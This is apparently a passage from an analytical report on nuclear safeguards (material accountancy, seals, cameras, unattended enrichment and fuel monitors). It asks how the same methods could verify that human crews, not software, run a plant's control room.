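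The loss was slow to appear in the accounts partly because of where the pipe broke. Liquid that did not reach the accountancy tank was never recorded as a receipt. The balance for the rest of the plant started from what the tank had received, so it could still be normal. The loss appeared only in the shipper-receiver difference, which compares the amount received with the amount calculated for the fuel before it arrived.

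BNFL's own investigators praised the safeguards department, with some reason. The accounts gave the first warning that anyone acted on, while several safety instruments were faulty. The investigators also wrote that the accounts were designed to provide overall balances, not to follow material in near real time. Lyman found this baffling after what the company had said in 2001, and called the earlier claim a bluff. He added that Euratom had access to the plant's data and ran its own statistical tests, but that there was no indication it had noticed the leak any sooner.

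Eight or nine months is much too slow by the IAEA's timeliness goals, which allow three months at most for plutonium. Nobody was trying to hide this accident, whereas a government stealing plutonium would also have tried to make the figures agree. But the temperature and level readings had shown the break in January. If someone had compared them with the accounts then, the plant could have found the leak about three months earlier, which supports the case for process monitoring.

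### Settling a shortfall years later

Large discrepancies can take years to resolve, but a plant can often resolve them because the plutonium is still on site. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument that could measure the powder inside the gloveboxes, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The agency wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator resisted.

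The Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then agreed to shut the factory, recover the powder and replace equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

A reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. A few months later, the government accounted for most of this on paper, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal tubes and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questioned how the figures could be so precise when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure.

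### Balancing operator-hours

No published safeguards practice applies this kind of balance to staffing, so what follows is an inference. The illustrative control room has five posts and needs 43,800 operator-hours a year. Suppose the plant pays each of its 25 operators for 2,000 hours, or 50,000 hours in all, of which leave, sickness and training take up 6,200. The remaining 43,800 should have been spent at the controls:

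hours unaccounted for = hours paid − leave, sickness and training − hours at the controls

With an error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 438 operator-hours. If the inspectorate wants the same detection and false alarm rates as for plutonium, the shortfall must reach 3.3 standard deviations, or about 1,445 operator-hours. A full eight-hour shift is 40 operator-hours, so the room could stand empty for about 36 shifts, or 12 days a year, before inspectors could reliably detect it from the balance. If only one operator were missing at a time, the room could be short-staffed for 1,445 hours, about a sixth of the year.

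More accurate measurement would not make this balance work, because hours differ from plutonium in ways that matter more than measurement error. Apart from the small amount that decays, plutonium missing from one place must be somewhere else, whereas an hour that nobody worked does not exist anywhere. Hours also cannot be stored, so the opening and closing stocks are always zero, and extra staff on Monday cannot make up for an empty room on Tuesday. If the host state sent ten operators to one shift and none to the next, the annual total would still be correct even though the plant had broken the rule for eight hours.

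An inspector also cannot remeasure a past shift, whereas at Tokai the operator could open the gloveboxes and weigh the powder years after it went missing from the accounts.

The worst problem is that every figure in the staffing balance comes from the host state. Nuclear accounts also start with the operator's figures, but inspectors can test them by analysing a sample, much as Lovett's bank examiner can count the cash in the vault. An inspector who has only the roster has no comparable way to check the hours. The assumed error of 1 per cent is misleading for the same reason. It covers honest mistakes, such as a badge reader missing someone, but a state that invents a shift can make the hours add up exactly.

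### Comparing records that should agree

Accountancy still offers one useful method for staffing, which is to compare figures that come from different sources. That is how THORP's safeguards department found the leak: the reactor owners' figures and the tank's measurements should have agreed, and they didn't. An inspector could compare the duty roster with other records that the plant keeps for its own reasons:

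- **Payroll** shows how many people the plant employs and who received extra pay for night work. If it paid only 18 operators, each would have had to work about 2,430 hours a year to fill the five posts, far more than the 1,752 hours declared.
- **Badge records** show when people entered and left. They can expose a rostered operator who never came through the gate.
- **Radiation dosimeters**, the personal monitors that workers wear, say little about a quiet night in a shielded control room. But if a dosimeter log places an operator inside the reactor building at 3 a.m., he was not at the controls.
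- **Training registers** show who was in a classroom or simulator, and therefore could not have been on shift.

Suppose the host state invents 36 shifts, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a contradiction in these records. If the chances are independent and the inspector compares every shift, she has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one contradiction. The calculation fails if the state uses software to generate all the records from a single false roster, because its mistakes are then no longer independent and there may be none to find.

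The method therefore works best when different organisations hold the records. Faking them would then require help from a private bank that pays the wages, an outside laboratory that reads the dosimeters and a separate training school, and any of their employees might reveal the deception. In a country where one ministry controls all three, agreement between the records is much weaker evidence that they are genuine.

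Even honestly kept records contain contradictions, because people forget their badges and swap shifts without telling anyone. The inspector would need to know how often contradictions occur at plants she trusts, or she would raise too many false alarms. Records with no errors might also deserve a closer look, since they could have been fabricated.

Even perfect records would show only who was at the plant, not who gave the commands. They also would not show that an operator stayed in the control room all night after passing through the gate, unless the room had its own badge reader and nobody lent a badge to a colleague.

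The host state should have to hand over the records each month, before the inspector says which shifts she wants to examine. Otherwise, it could alter the records for those shifts before she saw them. Once she had a copy, she could question operators about a shift they had supposedly worked and compare their answers with records the state could no longer change.

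## Seals and cameras at spent-fuel stores, and what they could watch in a control room

Plutonium accounts and duty rosters do not show what happened in a room between two inspections. To cover those weeks or months, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras, together called containment and surveillance. A typical use is monitoring spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium but is so dangerously radioactive that inspectors would rather establish once what is in a container and then make sure that nobody opens it.

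### From the reactor to the dry store

Most power reactors shut down for refuelling every year or two. Staff open the reactor, lift out the used fuel under water and move it to a nearby pond. After about five years of cooling, it can go to a longer-term store, normally within a few kilometres, according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*.

A refuelling can take weeks, so cameras record it in place of an inspector. Other cameras cover the pond and the points through which fuel could leave. Once staff have closed the reactor or loaded a storage cask, inspectors can seal it. In *Containment and Surveillance*, a chapter for a European training course, Richter pointed out that many casks have thick walls and that nobody intends to open them for stocktaking. Seals and cameras provide much of the evidence that the fuel in these casks is still there.

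Cameras work best in storage halls, where nothing large moves on most days, so a crane carrying a cask is easy to spot. The IAEA's 2011 handbook describes a typical arrangement as two or more cameras that together cover the whole storage area.

### How the seals work

IAEA seals do not lock anything. They are meant to make it hard to open something without leaving evidence.

The oldest type of seal is a metal cap, which the agency adapted in 1966 from one used by the American tax authority, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). A wire loops through the container's fastening, and the cap encloses both ends. The inside of the cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which the agency photographs before it issues the seal. At a later visit the inspector removes the seal, fits a new one and takes the old one to Vienna, where staff compare the marks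 with the photograph. The caps are cheap and tough and need no power, but the inspector leaves the plant without knowing whether the seal was genuine.

COBRA seals use a cable of many optical fibres instead of a wire. As the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable forms a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and can check it at the next visit without removing the seal. The agency often fits a COBRA seal alongside a metal one.

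Electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre, about eight a second in one widely used model. They record the date, time and duration of every opening. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its data. Plant staff may open and close these seals themselves, because the inspector can later compare each recorded opening with the work the plant declared.

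For containers under water in ponds, the agency has a sturdier seal, a bolt with metal discs set at random inside it. An inspector reads the discs' pattern with ultrasound, and part of the bolt breaks if anyone tries to remove it.

The IAEA is now replacing its two best-known types of seal. In August 2025 it reported that a passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot was gradually replacing the metal cap. A new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states.

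### The box matters as much as the seal

A cabinet with an intact seal on its door can still be opened if its back is loose, so inspectors have to examine the whole enclosure and the wire as well as the seal. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that develops safeguards equipment, considered the container as important as the seal and thought the problem still received too little attention. Sandia asked, "How do you verify a container you don't own?", because the IAEA can design the boxes for its own instruments, but the plant chooses the casks and storage containers.

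One laser system maps the tiny cracks, pits and dents on a container's surface or along its weld, so that a later scan would show whether anyone had cut the container open and welded it shut again. Inspectors used it on spent-fuel casks in Canada in 2024. Another system, the laser curtain, detects anything that enters a defined area, which can spare inspectors from sealing every cask separately. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed curtains at five facilities in four states.

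An independent organisation assesses every type of seal that the IAEA authorises for weaknesses that the agency can then correct. Choosing between the types objectively is harder. In *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance*, Gonçalves, Funk and Richter described a trial in which a group of European specialists compared three seals for the lid of a spent-fuel cask. The specialists listed seven requirements and rated each seal from −1 to +1 on each. An older electronic seal scored a total of 4.5, the metal cap seal −1 and the COBRA seal −1.5.

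The electronic seal did well mainly because inspectors could read it remotely, but only the metal cap met the requirement to work in strong radiation. If that requirement is essential, the total is misleading. None of the seven requirements covered how hard it is to get past a seal undetected. The specialists had not settled how to weigh cost against reliability or workers' exposure to radiation.

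### Cameras, and the people who review the pictures

Richter recalled that in the early days of surveillance, IAEA inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in hotel bathtubs. The agency's current cameras take digital pictures, up to one a second, and a fisheye lens can cover more than 180 degrees. A tamper-indicating core protects the image sensor and the secret keys with which the camera signs its pictures, so an inspector can detect later alterations. In 2011 the agency expected to finish replacing its older cameras by 2020, and by mid-2025 it had almost done so.

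The IAEA had 1,133 cameras in 2009 and 1,414 in 2022, and the total has changed little since. The number of seals its inspectors verified fell from about 28,200 in 2009 to 25,600 in 2022 and just over 24,000 in 2025.

These cameras take still pictures because stills use less battery power than film and are easier to analyse. The interval between pictures depends on how quickly someone could remove the material. The agency wants at least two pictures of any movement, to show its direction. If a crane needs 20 minutes to carry a cask across the camera's view, a picture every ten minutes is enough. Intervals range from one second to ten minutes or more, and are shorter in enrichment plants than in stores.

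Even a camera that takes one picture every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year. Software picks out the pictures in which something has moved, and the inspector checks whether the movements match the operations the plant declared. Some cameras record only when the scene changes or another sensor triggers them. According to Richter, this can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20.

Machine learning is beginning to do more of the sorting. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software to analyse surveillance pictures at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency called the saving in inspectors' time "substantial" but did not quantify it. It was also preparing to add a second object-detection method, with support from the European Commission.

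### Two devices on one route

Where spent fuel is hard to reach and remeasure, the IAEA often puts two devices on each route the fuel could plausibly leave by. These may be two types of seal, a seal and a camera, or two surveillance systems that use different techniques. The agency's handbook requires the devices to work independently and have no failure mode in common.

Suppose two devices would each miss one in ten attempts to remove spent fuel. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one attempt in a hundred. But two cameras in the same hall both fail when it goes dark, so the second adds almost nothing. A camera and a seal make a better pair because the seal still works in the dark.

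These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Richter explained that nobody can calculate a probability of detection for a facility where inspectors take no measurements, or only qualitative ones. Gonçalves and colleagues likewise described the results of seals and cameras as impossible to quantify and partly a matter of judgement. In the year to June 2025, the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other field systems worked without failure in more than 99.9 per cent of uses, but that figure does not measure how likely they are to detect cheating.

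### Genuine pictures of staged scenes

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the inspector closed it. A signed picture shows that a particular camera took it and that nobody has altered it since. Neither shows that the contents or the scene were what they seemed to be. If a container held the wrong thing when the inspector sealed it, an intact seal shows only that the wrong thing is still inside.

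Designers of safeguards equipment know about this gap. Sandia National Laboratories said that the physical scene in front of the camera needs authentication, as do the camera, the computers and the communication link. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder for its cameras to counter tampering in front of the lens.

At a pond, inspectors can also go back and check the fuel itself. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint glow, called Cerenkov radiation. An inspector with a special viewer can see whether an object shaped like a fuel assembly also glows like one, which a photograph cannot show.

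A control room has no equivalent of spent fuel's glow to confirm that the people at the consoles are running the plant. Cameras could record genuine footage of five people in the right uniforms sitting at consoles that control nothing while software runs the plant from the next building.

An inspector could still make such a performance harder to stage. If the camera's view includes the reactor's power display, she can check the reading against the electricity that the grid received at that minute, which would link the display to the plant. She could also telephone the room at random and ask an operator to make an agreed gesture to the camera, which would show that the scene was live. To establish that the people on camera were running the plant, she would also need evidence of where the commands came from, and video could be only one part of that evidence.

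### Sealing the control room

Any use of these devices in the illustrative control room is an inference. Seals are easier to transfer than cameras, because many things in a control room should stay still. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* says that an IAEA seal on a bolt can already show that a door, a crane or a piece of equipment has not moved while inspectors are away.

Suppose the room has 20 cabinets of control electronics, six ports through which a remote computer could connect, and four panels from which someone could operate valves and pumps without using the consoles. Sealing them all would take 30 seals, preferably electronic ones. The ports are most like a spent-fuel cask. The host state has promised that nobody can transfer the crew's powers to software or a remote terminal, so the ports should never open, and any recorded opening would need an explanation.

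Cabinets are more trouble because technicians have to open them for maintenance. If they open each of 20 cabinets every two months, the seals will record 120 openings a year. The inspector can compare each opening with the maintenance log and ask about, for example, a cabinet that was open for 40 minutes at 3 a.m. with no work scheduled. Seals don't lock anything, so in an emergency staff can break any of them at once and explain it afterwards.

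The record shows that the cabinet was open, but not what the technician did inside. An inspector could photograph the wiring before and after planned work, and compare laser scans of the room with earlier ones, as the IAEA does in nuclear plants. These checks would reveal a new cable or console but not a change of software. Software installed before she sealed the cabinet, or later through a permitted connection, would leave every seal intact. The seals also protect only equipment the host state has declared, so an undeclared second control room elsewhere would have none.

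The workload depends heavily on the type of seal. If inspectors checked 30 seals by hand every month in each of 100 control rooms, they would make 36,000 checks a year, 50% more than the IAEA made in 2025 for all the world's safeguarded nuclear material. Seals that inspectors could read remotely would avoid most of the travel.

### Counting the crew

Cameras could watch the control room between visits. Suppose the parties agree to ignore absences of less than five minutes. To get two pictures of any longer absence, the camera must take one every two and a half minutes, or 210,240 a year. It would photograph a 22-minute lapse, like the one at Byron, at least eight times. It would have only a 3 to 7 per cent chance of photographing a lapse of five to ten seconds, like the one at H. B. Robinson, but the parties have agreed to ignore lapses that short.

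Software that detects movement would save little work here, because people in a control room move all the time. The inspectorate would need software that counts people instead. Counting is fairly easy in a control room, since the light is steady, the camera is fixed and there are nearly always five people. But if the software counted too few people in one picture in 1,000, it would still raise about 210 false alarms a year.

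A second camera at a different angle would prevent more false alarms than requiring two low counts in a row. Requiring two counts would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but an operator who sits behind a tall cabinet may be out of view for ten minutes, and every picture in that time will contain the same error.

Counting five people when only four are present is the more serious error, because nobody would investigate. To be 95 per cent confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 pictures, testers would have to run the software on about 3,000 pictures of an understaffed room without a single mistake. The pictures would also have to vary, since 3,000 shots of the same four people in the same chairs would test very little. The IAEA authorises its own image software for particular facilities, and an inspectorate for control rooms should do the same, because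 software that works in one room may fail in another with different furniture.

Even a correct count does not identify the people counted, so counting software would not have flagged the trainees at Shearon Harris. To catch a substitution like that, the inspector would need pictures sharp enough to compare with the declared list of operators, and even those would not show who was making the decisions.

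### Filming people at work

Cameras at a spent-fuel pond film people only incidentally, but a camera in a control room would be there to film the operators, each for up to 1,752 hours a year. It would record who dozes, who argues with the supervisor and who talks to the inspector. The host state, which employs or at least regulates the operators, could use the footage to punish them.

A camera in a control room could reveal the host state's secrets. Screens may show how the plant responds to faults, and in a weapons plant almost anything in view could be sensitive. The IAEA already encrypts surveillance data and generally does not give individual states the detailed information its equipment collects. These measures protect the plant's secrets from other states but not from the IAEA itself, which a suspicious government may trust no more than it trusts those states.

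Several arrangements could limit what the cameras reveal, but each costs the inspector some evidence:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What the inspector loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures stay on site, in a box that both sides have sealed | Everything, except when an inspector is reviewing pictures | She learns of an absence only at her next visit |
| Only the head count leaves the site | Faces, screens and conversations | She has to trust the counting software |
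| The sensor produces only blurred or low-resolution pictures | Faces and the text on screens | She cannot recognise operators and may find a staged scene harder to spot |

On-site review is the only one of the three with a direct precedent, since IAEA inspectors already examine some surveillance data at the plant. Blurring would remove the evidence needed to detect trainees working in operators' positions, so privacy conflicts directly with checking qualifications.

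Combining the first two arrangements would preserve more of the evidence. The head count would leave the site continuously, while the full pictures stayed in the sealed box. At each visit the inspector would choose 150 moments at random and compare the pictures with the counts. If 2 per cent of the counts were wrong, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. She would see only a few minutes of each operator's working life, and could check the faces in those pictures against the list.

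Another possibility is to film less, and a camera built for a different purpose could be a model. Sandia National Laboratories developed it with ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The camera takes frequent pictures during the delay, which can last up to two hours, between the announcement of an ABACC inspection and the inspectors' arrival at the place they want to see.

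A control-room camera could stay off until the inspectorate switched it on, without warning, for two hours at a time. Fifty such sessions a year would film about 1 per cent of working time. If the room were understaffed for 10 per cent of the year, the chance that at least one session would start while staff were missing would be over 99 per cent. If it were understaffed for only 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours, the chance would fall to about 39 per cent. Raising that chance would take more filming, so the parties would have to decide how much privacy to give up to catch the smaller violation.

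Labour law would complicate any of these schemes. In some countries an employer must consult staff representatives, or get their agreement, before monitoring people at work. A host state could cite such a law in good faith, or as a pretext for keeping the inspectorate's cameras out. The parties would therefore need to settle the terms of monitoring before the treaty took effect, including a ban on using the pictures to discipline staff. The operators would have good reason to support such a ban, and so would the inspectorate, which might depend on their willingness to talk.

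## Sensors that run without an inspector: the enrichment monitor at Natanz and fuel counters at reactors

Cameras and seals can show that something was moved or opened, but they cannot measure what was inside. For that, the IAEA relies on unattended radiation detectors and other instruments. Some of these monitor how a plant is running as well as what it holds, which probably makes them the closest technical precedent for verifying a requirement for human operators.

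### A limit on how Natanz ran

In its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers and the EU, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90. The deal also capped the capacity of the enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, at 5,060 centrifuges, according to The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*. Inspectors can count centrifuges but cannot tell by looking how far the gas inside is being enriched.

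Inspectors used to check enrichment levels by taking samples. The IAEA said that results could take three weeks or longer, mostly because samples had to be shipped from Iran to Austria. In January 2016, it installed an online enrichment monitor at Natanz, on pipes that carry gas out of the centrifuges. According to *OLEM* (2016), an article by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, American laboratories originally developed the device to monitor an agreement with Russia on diluting highly enriched uranium.

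The uranium flows through the pipe as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and a crystal detector outside the pipe counts them. The count alone is not enough, because twice as many gamma rays could mean twice the enrichment or twice as much gas. Pressure and temperature sensors therefore supply the density of the gas. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, gave the calculation as

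enrichment = *K* × (*R* − *B*) ÷ *ρ*

where *R* is the number of gamma rays counted per second, *B* is the background from sources other than the gas, and *ρ* is the gas density. The constant *K* depends on the pipe, the detector and the method of counting.

Over two weeks in August 2014, the team pumped gas of five known enrichments, from 0.71 to 93.7 per cent, around a test loop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They set *K* using the gas at 4.62 per cent and checked it against the others. In one run at 6 per cent, the detector counted 14.1 gamma rays per second above background, in gas with a density of about 1.1 kg per cubic metre. With their *K* of 0.467, that gives 0.467 × 14.1 ÷ 1.1, or 6.0 per cent. The same calculation for a run at 2.97 per cent gives about 3.1, about a twentieth too high.

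The uncertainty in *K* was between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of its value, depending on how the counts were processed. These figures come from a laboratory, where conditions are easier than in a working plant. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* described a related monitor that Los Alamos National Laboratory tested with the European enrichment company Urenco. The monitor's error was normally below 1 per cent of the reading, although some readings jumped.

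Such a monitor would almost certainly detect enrichment to 20 per cent, but it could not distinguish gas at 3.67 per cent from gas at 3.70 per cent. The IAEA planned to keep taking some samples because laboratory analysis is more precise.

### Two ways to get a false reading

Some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipe and emits the same gamma rays as the gas. Ely, Guerrero and colleagues (2021) noted in *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* that the detector cannot distinguish the deposits from the gas by their gamma rays.

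Analysts can distinguish gamma rays from the gas from those produced by deposits in the pipe by waiting for the pressure to change. When more gas enters the pipe, the gas produces more gamma rays but the deposits do not. Plotting the count against the density of the gas gives a straight line. Its slope gives the enrichment, and its height at zero density gives the background. This does not work if the pressure hardly changes. In that case, March-Leuba and colleagues estimated the background by assuming that the declared enrichment was correct, which makes the measurement less independent of the operator.

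Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another American government laboratory, has built a prototype that measures gas and deposits separately and in real time. It uses an array of detectors behind two kinds of opening, which admit different proportions of gamma rays from the gas and the pipe wall. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) described tests at a centre in the United Kingdom, planned to last months so that deposits could build up.

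The pressure reading is the other weak point. The IAEA can install its own sensor or take a signal from the operator's gauge. If the gauge reads too high, the gas seems denser than it is, so the calculated enrichment comes out too low. To disguise 5 per cent enrichment as 3.67 per cent, an operator would need a gauge that read 36 per cent too high. To disguise 60 per cent, the gauge would have to show more than 16 times the true pressure, which would be much harder to explain. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a PNNL study, reported that the IAEA wanted a way to measure gas density independently.

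### From stocks to operations

The monitor at Natanz checked whether the operator kept to a limit on how the plant ran. The operator could break the limit while the amount of uranium in the plant matched the declaration, and an annual stocktaking might not reveal the breach until months later. *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014) describes the purpose as permanent assurance that operators handle the gas as declared and do not produce highly enriched uranium.

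The device also kept inspectors away from most of the plant's secrets. Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) explained in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that the IAEA designed it to be installed outside the centrifuge halls. Verifying an operator requirement would similarly need a way to measure one thing about a plant without exposing everything else.

But the monitor covered only the pipes it was attached to, so it could not have detected a second, secret plant. It also depended on Iran's continued consent, and the IAEA removed it in June 2022 at Iran's request (IAEA, 2022).

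### Counting fuel at CANDU reactors

Most power reactors must shut down to refuel, which outsiders would notice, but CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, can refuel while running, and their machines replace several bundles of fuel a day. Whitlock and Trask (2011) wrote in *Operational Transparency* that the IAEA considers these reactors adequately safeguarded, but at greater expense than other designs.

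The agency counts the bundles at two points. The core discharge monitor, in an area that people cannot enter, measures neutrons and gamma rays as each bundle leaves the reactor. The bundle counter is on the route to the storage pond, and its detectors are placed so that their signals also show which way a bundle is moving, even when two travel together, as they normally do. Direction matters because staff sometimes send bundles back from the pond to the reactor, according to *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer*.

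A third instrument, the "yes/no" monitor, covers openings outside the normal route. Used fuel should never pass through them, so the monitor only has to detect whether any has.

Bundle counters date back to at least 1979, when *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter for 600 MW CANDU* (Allen and Stirling) described a prototype with four Geiger counters and a microprocessor. A typical CANDU reactor now has about 20 sensors.

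Every bundle that leaves the core should also be detected on its way to the pond, so inspectors can compare the two counts with each other and with the operator's declaration. At some CANDUs, however, the refuelling method makes it hard to convert the core signal into a number of bundles. Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl (2021), in *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method*, tried several machine learning methods for this. A neural network gave good results but needed a lot of computing power. Simpler decision trees did at least as well, and inspectors can follow how they reach a result. The IAEA chose a decision tree for these reactors.

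### Trusting a reading that nobody watched

An unattended system has to work for months without a visit. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, a typical one has a tamper-indicating cabinet containing a computer, a data collection unit and a backup power supply for short outages. One of the agency's portable neutron detectors can run for more than eight weeks on its battery. Before installing a system, the IAEA tests it at its Vienna headquarters with simulated signals for at least 90 days, which was the usual gap between inspections. Faulty parts are then more likely to fail there, where engineers can easily replace them.

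A sensor that sends nothing may have had nothing to record, or it may have broken down. Health reports, which are regular messages about the equipment's own condition, help inspectors tell the difference. An earlier enrichment monitor sent a health report twice a day, and an alarm if it could not confirm that the enrichment was low.

Each reading needs a time stamp so that an inspector can match a burst of radiation with the camera picture from the same moment. To sign the reading and time stamp digitally, the instrument uses a secret key to compute a code from them. The inspectorate checks the code when the data arrive, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single digit. Encryption separately stops outsiders from reading the data.

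A valid signature does not show that the instrument was measuring the right thing, just as a signed picture can show a staged scene. If someone holds a lamp to a thermometer, the instrument will sign the wrong temperature.

Unattended systems are common, but remote transmission is less so. In 2016 the IAEA had about 160 unattended systems, with 700 detectors and sensors, in more than 40 countries. According to its figures, it monitored 137 facilities remotely in 2018, about a tenth of all the places under safeguards. At the others, inspectors had to collect any recorded data on site.

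### Sharing instruments with the operator

A plant already has thousands of sensors, and using some of them for safeguards saves money and space. One system for monitoring plutonium powder has 142 neutron detectors, which the operator owns and shares with the inspectorate. At reprocessing plants, the IAEA can connect its own pressure instruments to the tubes that the operator uses to measure the liquid in a tank, so the operator does not handle the agency's readings.

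Whitlock and Trask proposed going much further at CANDU reactors by giving the IAEA the same signals as the control room, including hundreds of measurements of temperature, pressure and neutron levels, and the positions of the refuelling machines. The IAEA's software would reduce these to fewer than ten indicators, any of which could show a significant departure from normal operation. The IAEA can already consult much of this data, but does so only to investigate an anomaly.

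Whitlock and Trask suggested two ways to detect false data. One was to add a changing electronic signature to each signal at its source, so that nobody could substitute an old recording. The other was to check the signals against each other. For example, the pattern of neutrons in the core implies which fuel needs replacing, and software could compare this with what the refuelling machines did. Whitlock and Trask thought it would be difficult for a cheat to imitate hundreds of signals that all depend on one another.

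That may underestimate a government's resources. Nuclear plants train their operators on simulators, which produce mutually consistent readings without a real reactor. A state could adapt one to feed false data to the inspectorate. Checks between signals are therefore much stronger if at least one signal comes from an instrument that the host state does not control. The inspectorate should also tap each shared signal as close to the sensor as possible, before it reaches the operator's computers, and seal the connection.

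### Detecting people

The unattended systems in the IAEA's 2011 handbook measure radiation, temperature, pressure, weight and similar quantities. None of them detects people, so it is an inference that this approach could work in the illustrative control room. It would require a signal as closely tied to human work as gamma rays are to uranium-235.

There is no such signal, and the reason is partly that the cheat's task is reversed. At Natanz the forbidden material emitted the gamma rays, so a cheat would have had to hide them. In a control room, the required people produce the signal, so a cheat would have to imitate it. Imitation is often easier:

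| Sensor | What it measures | What else could produce the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Small movements, including breathing | A fan, or a motor that moves a plate by a few millimetres |
| Carbon dioxide meter | Exhaled gas that builds up in the room | A slow release from a gas cylinder |
| Access gate | Badges or bodies passing through a door | A badge that someone else carries |
| Console input | Key presses and mouse movements | Software, or a device that imitates a keyboard |
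| Key switch | An electrical contact that closes when someone turns a key | A motor, or a wire across the contact |

Radar looks the most useful for detecting presence. It works in the dark and doesn't record faces or screens, so it could replace some of the cameras that operators would object to. But it may mistake two people sitting close together for one, and regular breathing doesn't show that an operator is awake.

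Carbon dioxide levels change too slowly to track how many of the crew are in the room. Suppose the room has a volume of 300 cubic metres and receives 50 litres of fresh air a second, and each person exhales about 0.3 litres of carbon dioxide a minute. Each person then eventually raises the level by about 100 parts per million. If one of the five leaves, the level will eventually fall by 100, but after five minutes it will have fallen by only about 5, and opening a door could cause the same drop. After 22 minutes, the length of the lapse at Byron, it would have fallen by about 20. Even if the whole crew left, the level would take about ten minutes to fall by 50 parts per million, which is a typical error for an ordinary meter.

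It would also be easy to fake. Five people exhale about 90 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, so a cylinder with 10 kg of the gas could match their output for about two and a half days.

Error rates from building engineers' tests of occupancy sensors would be a poor guide here, because those tests were mostly for controlling lighting and ventilation, and office workers have little reason to fool the sensors. The Oak Ridge experiment is a better model, since the team tested their monitor on gas of known enrichment, including gas far above the limit at Natanz. Testers could likewise put crews of known size, from zero to five people, in a control room, and then try to fool the sensors with motors, heaters and gas cylinders. If the sensors exposed all of 60 varied attempts, the testers could be 95 per cent confident of exposing at least 95 per cent of similar ones, but they would learn little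 about tricks they had not thought of.

### Counting and identifying people at the door

An access gate works much like a bundle counter. It has to record direction and detect when two people go through together. Because it tracks the number of people in the room by adding entries and subtracting exits, a single mistake makes every later total wrong until someone corrects it. If people cross 60 times a day and the gate miscounts one crossing in 1,000, it will make a mistake about every 17 days.

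The CANDU solution is to count at two points. The control room could do the same, with a gate at the door and a radar inside, and the inspectorate could reset the gate's total whenever the radar gave a clear count.

The gate is also the only one of the five sensors that offers much evidence of qualification. With a fingerprint reader, it could check each person against the 25 operators on the declared list, which would stop people from borrowing badges. It would probably have flagged the trainees at Shearon Harris if they were not on the list. But it would not show whether the people on the list are competent, and the host state may not want a foreign body to hold its operators' fingerprints. The reader could store the fingerprints on site in a sealed box and send out only whether each scan matched.

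### Linking a key to the reactor's power

Console input is closer to the work than breathing is, but software can generate it, and a good crew may touch the controls very little on a quiet night. Railways partly solve the problem of long gaps between inputs with devices that stop a train unless the driver presses a button or pedal from time to time. A similar prompt in the control room would show that something had responded, but if the prompt appeared on a screen, software could answer it too.

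A key switch can be a stronger check on human control than a console if the command cannot take effect without it. Suppose the circuit that raises a reactor's power stays disconnected until someone turns a key in the control room. Software could still calculate when to raise power, but it could not raise it by itself. The switch should spring back after use, because otherwise an operator could leave it on all night and let the software raise power unattended.

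The inspectorate could then compare the key switch's record with the reactor's power. At a CANDU, the core discharge monitor's readings also track the reactor's power, so the agency already has an instrument that can show when the power rises. Suppose it records 40 rises in a month while the key switch records 37 turns. The host state would have to explain the other three. Some might have an innocent cause, such as a change in coolant temperature, which can make the power drift a little. The parties would therefore need to agree how large a rise must be to count.

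This is the best evidence of command that unattended sensors can offer, because the inspectorate itself measures the result of the command. But a hidden motor could turn the key, which is one reason to seal the switch's housing and keep a camera on it. The comparison also covers only one command on the illustrative list, and bypassing a protection system may leave no trace in the reactor's power.

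The inspectorate could also look for signs of automation instead of signs of people, as the yes/no monitor looks for fuel where none should be. It could put a small device on each declared connection through which a remote computer might send commands. The device would record whether any data had passed, without reading them, so it would reveal few secrets. As with the sealed ports, any activity would call for an explanation. A cheat would again have to hide a signal, as an operator at Natanz would. But like the seals, the device would miss undeclared equipment and software already inside the plant's control computers.

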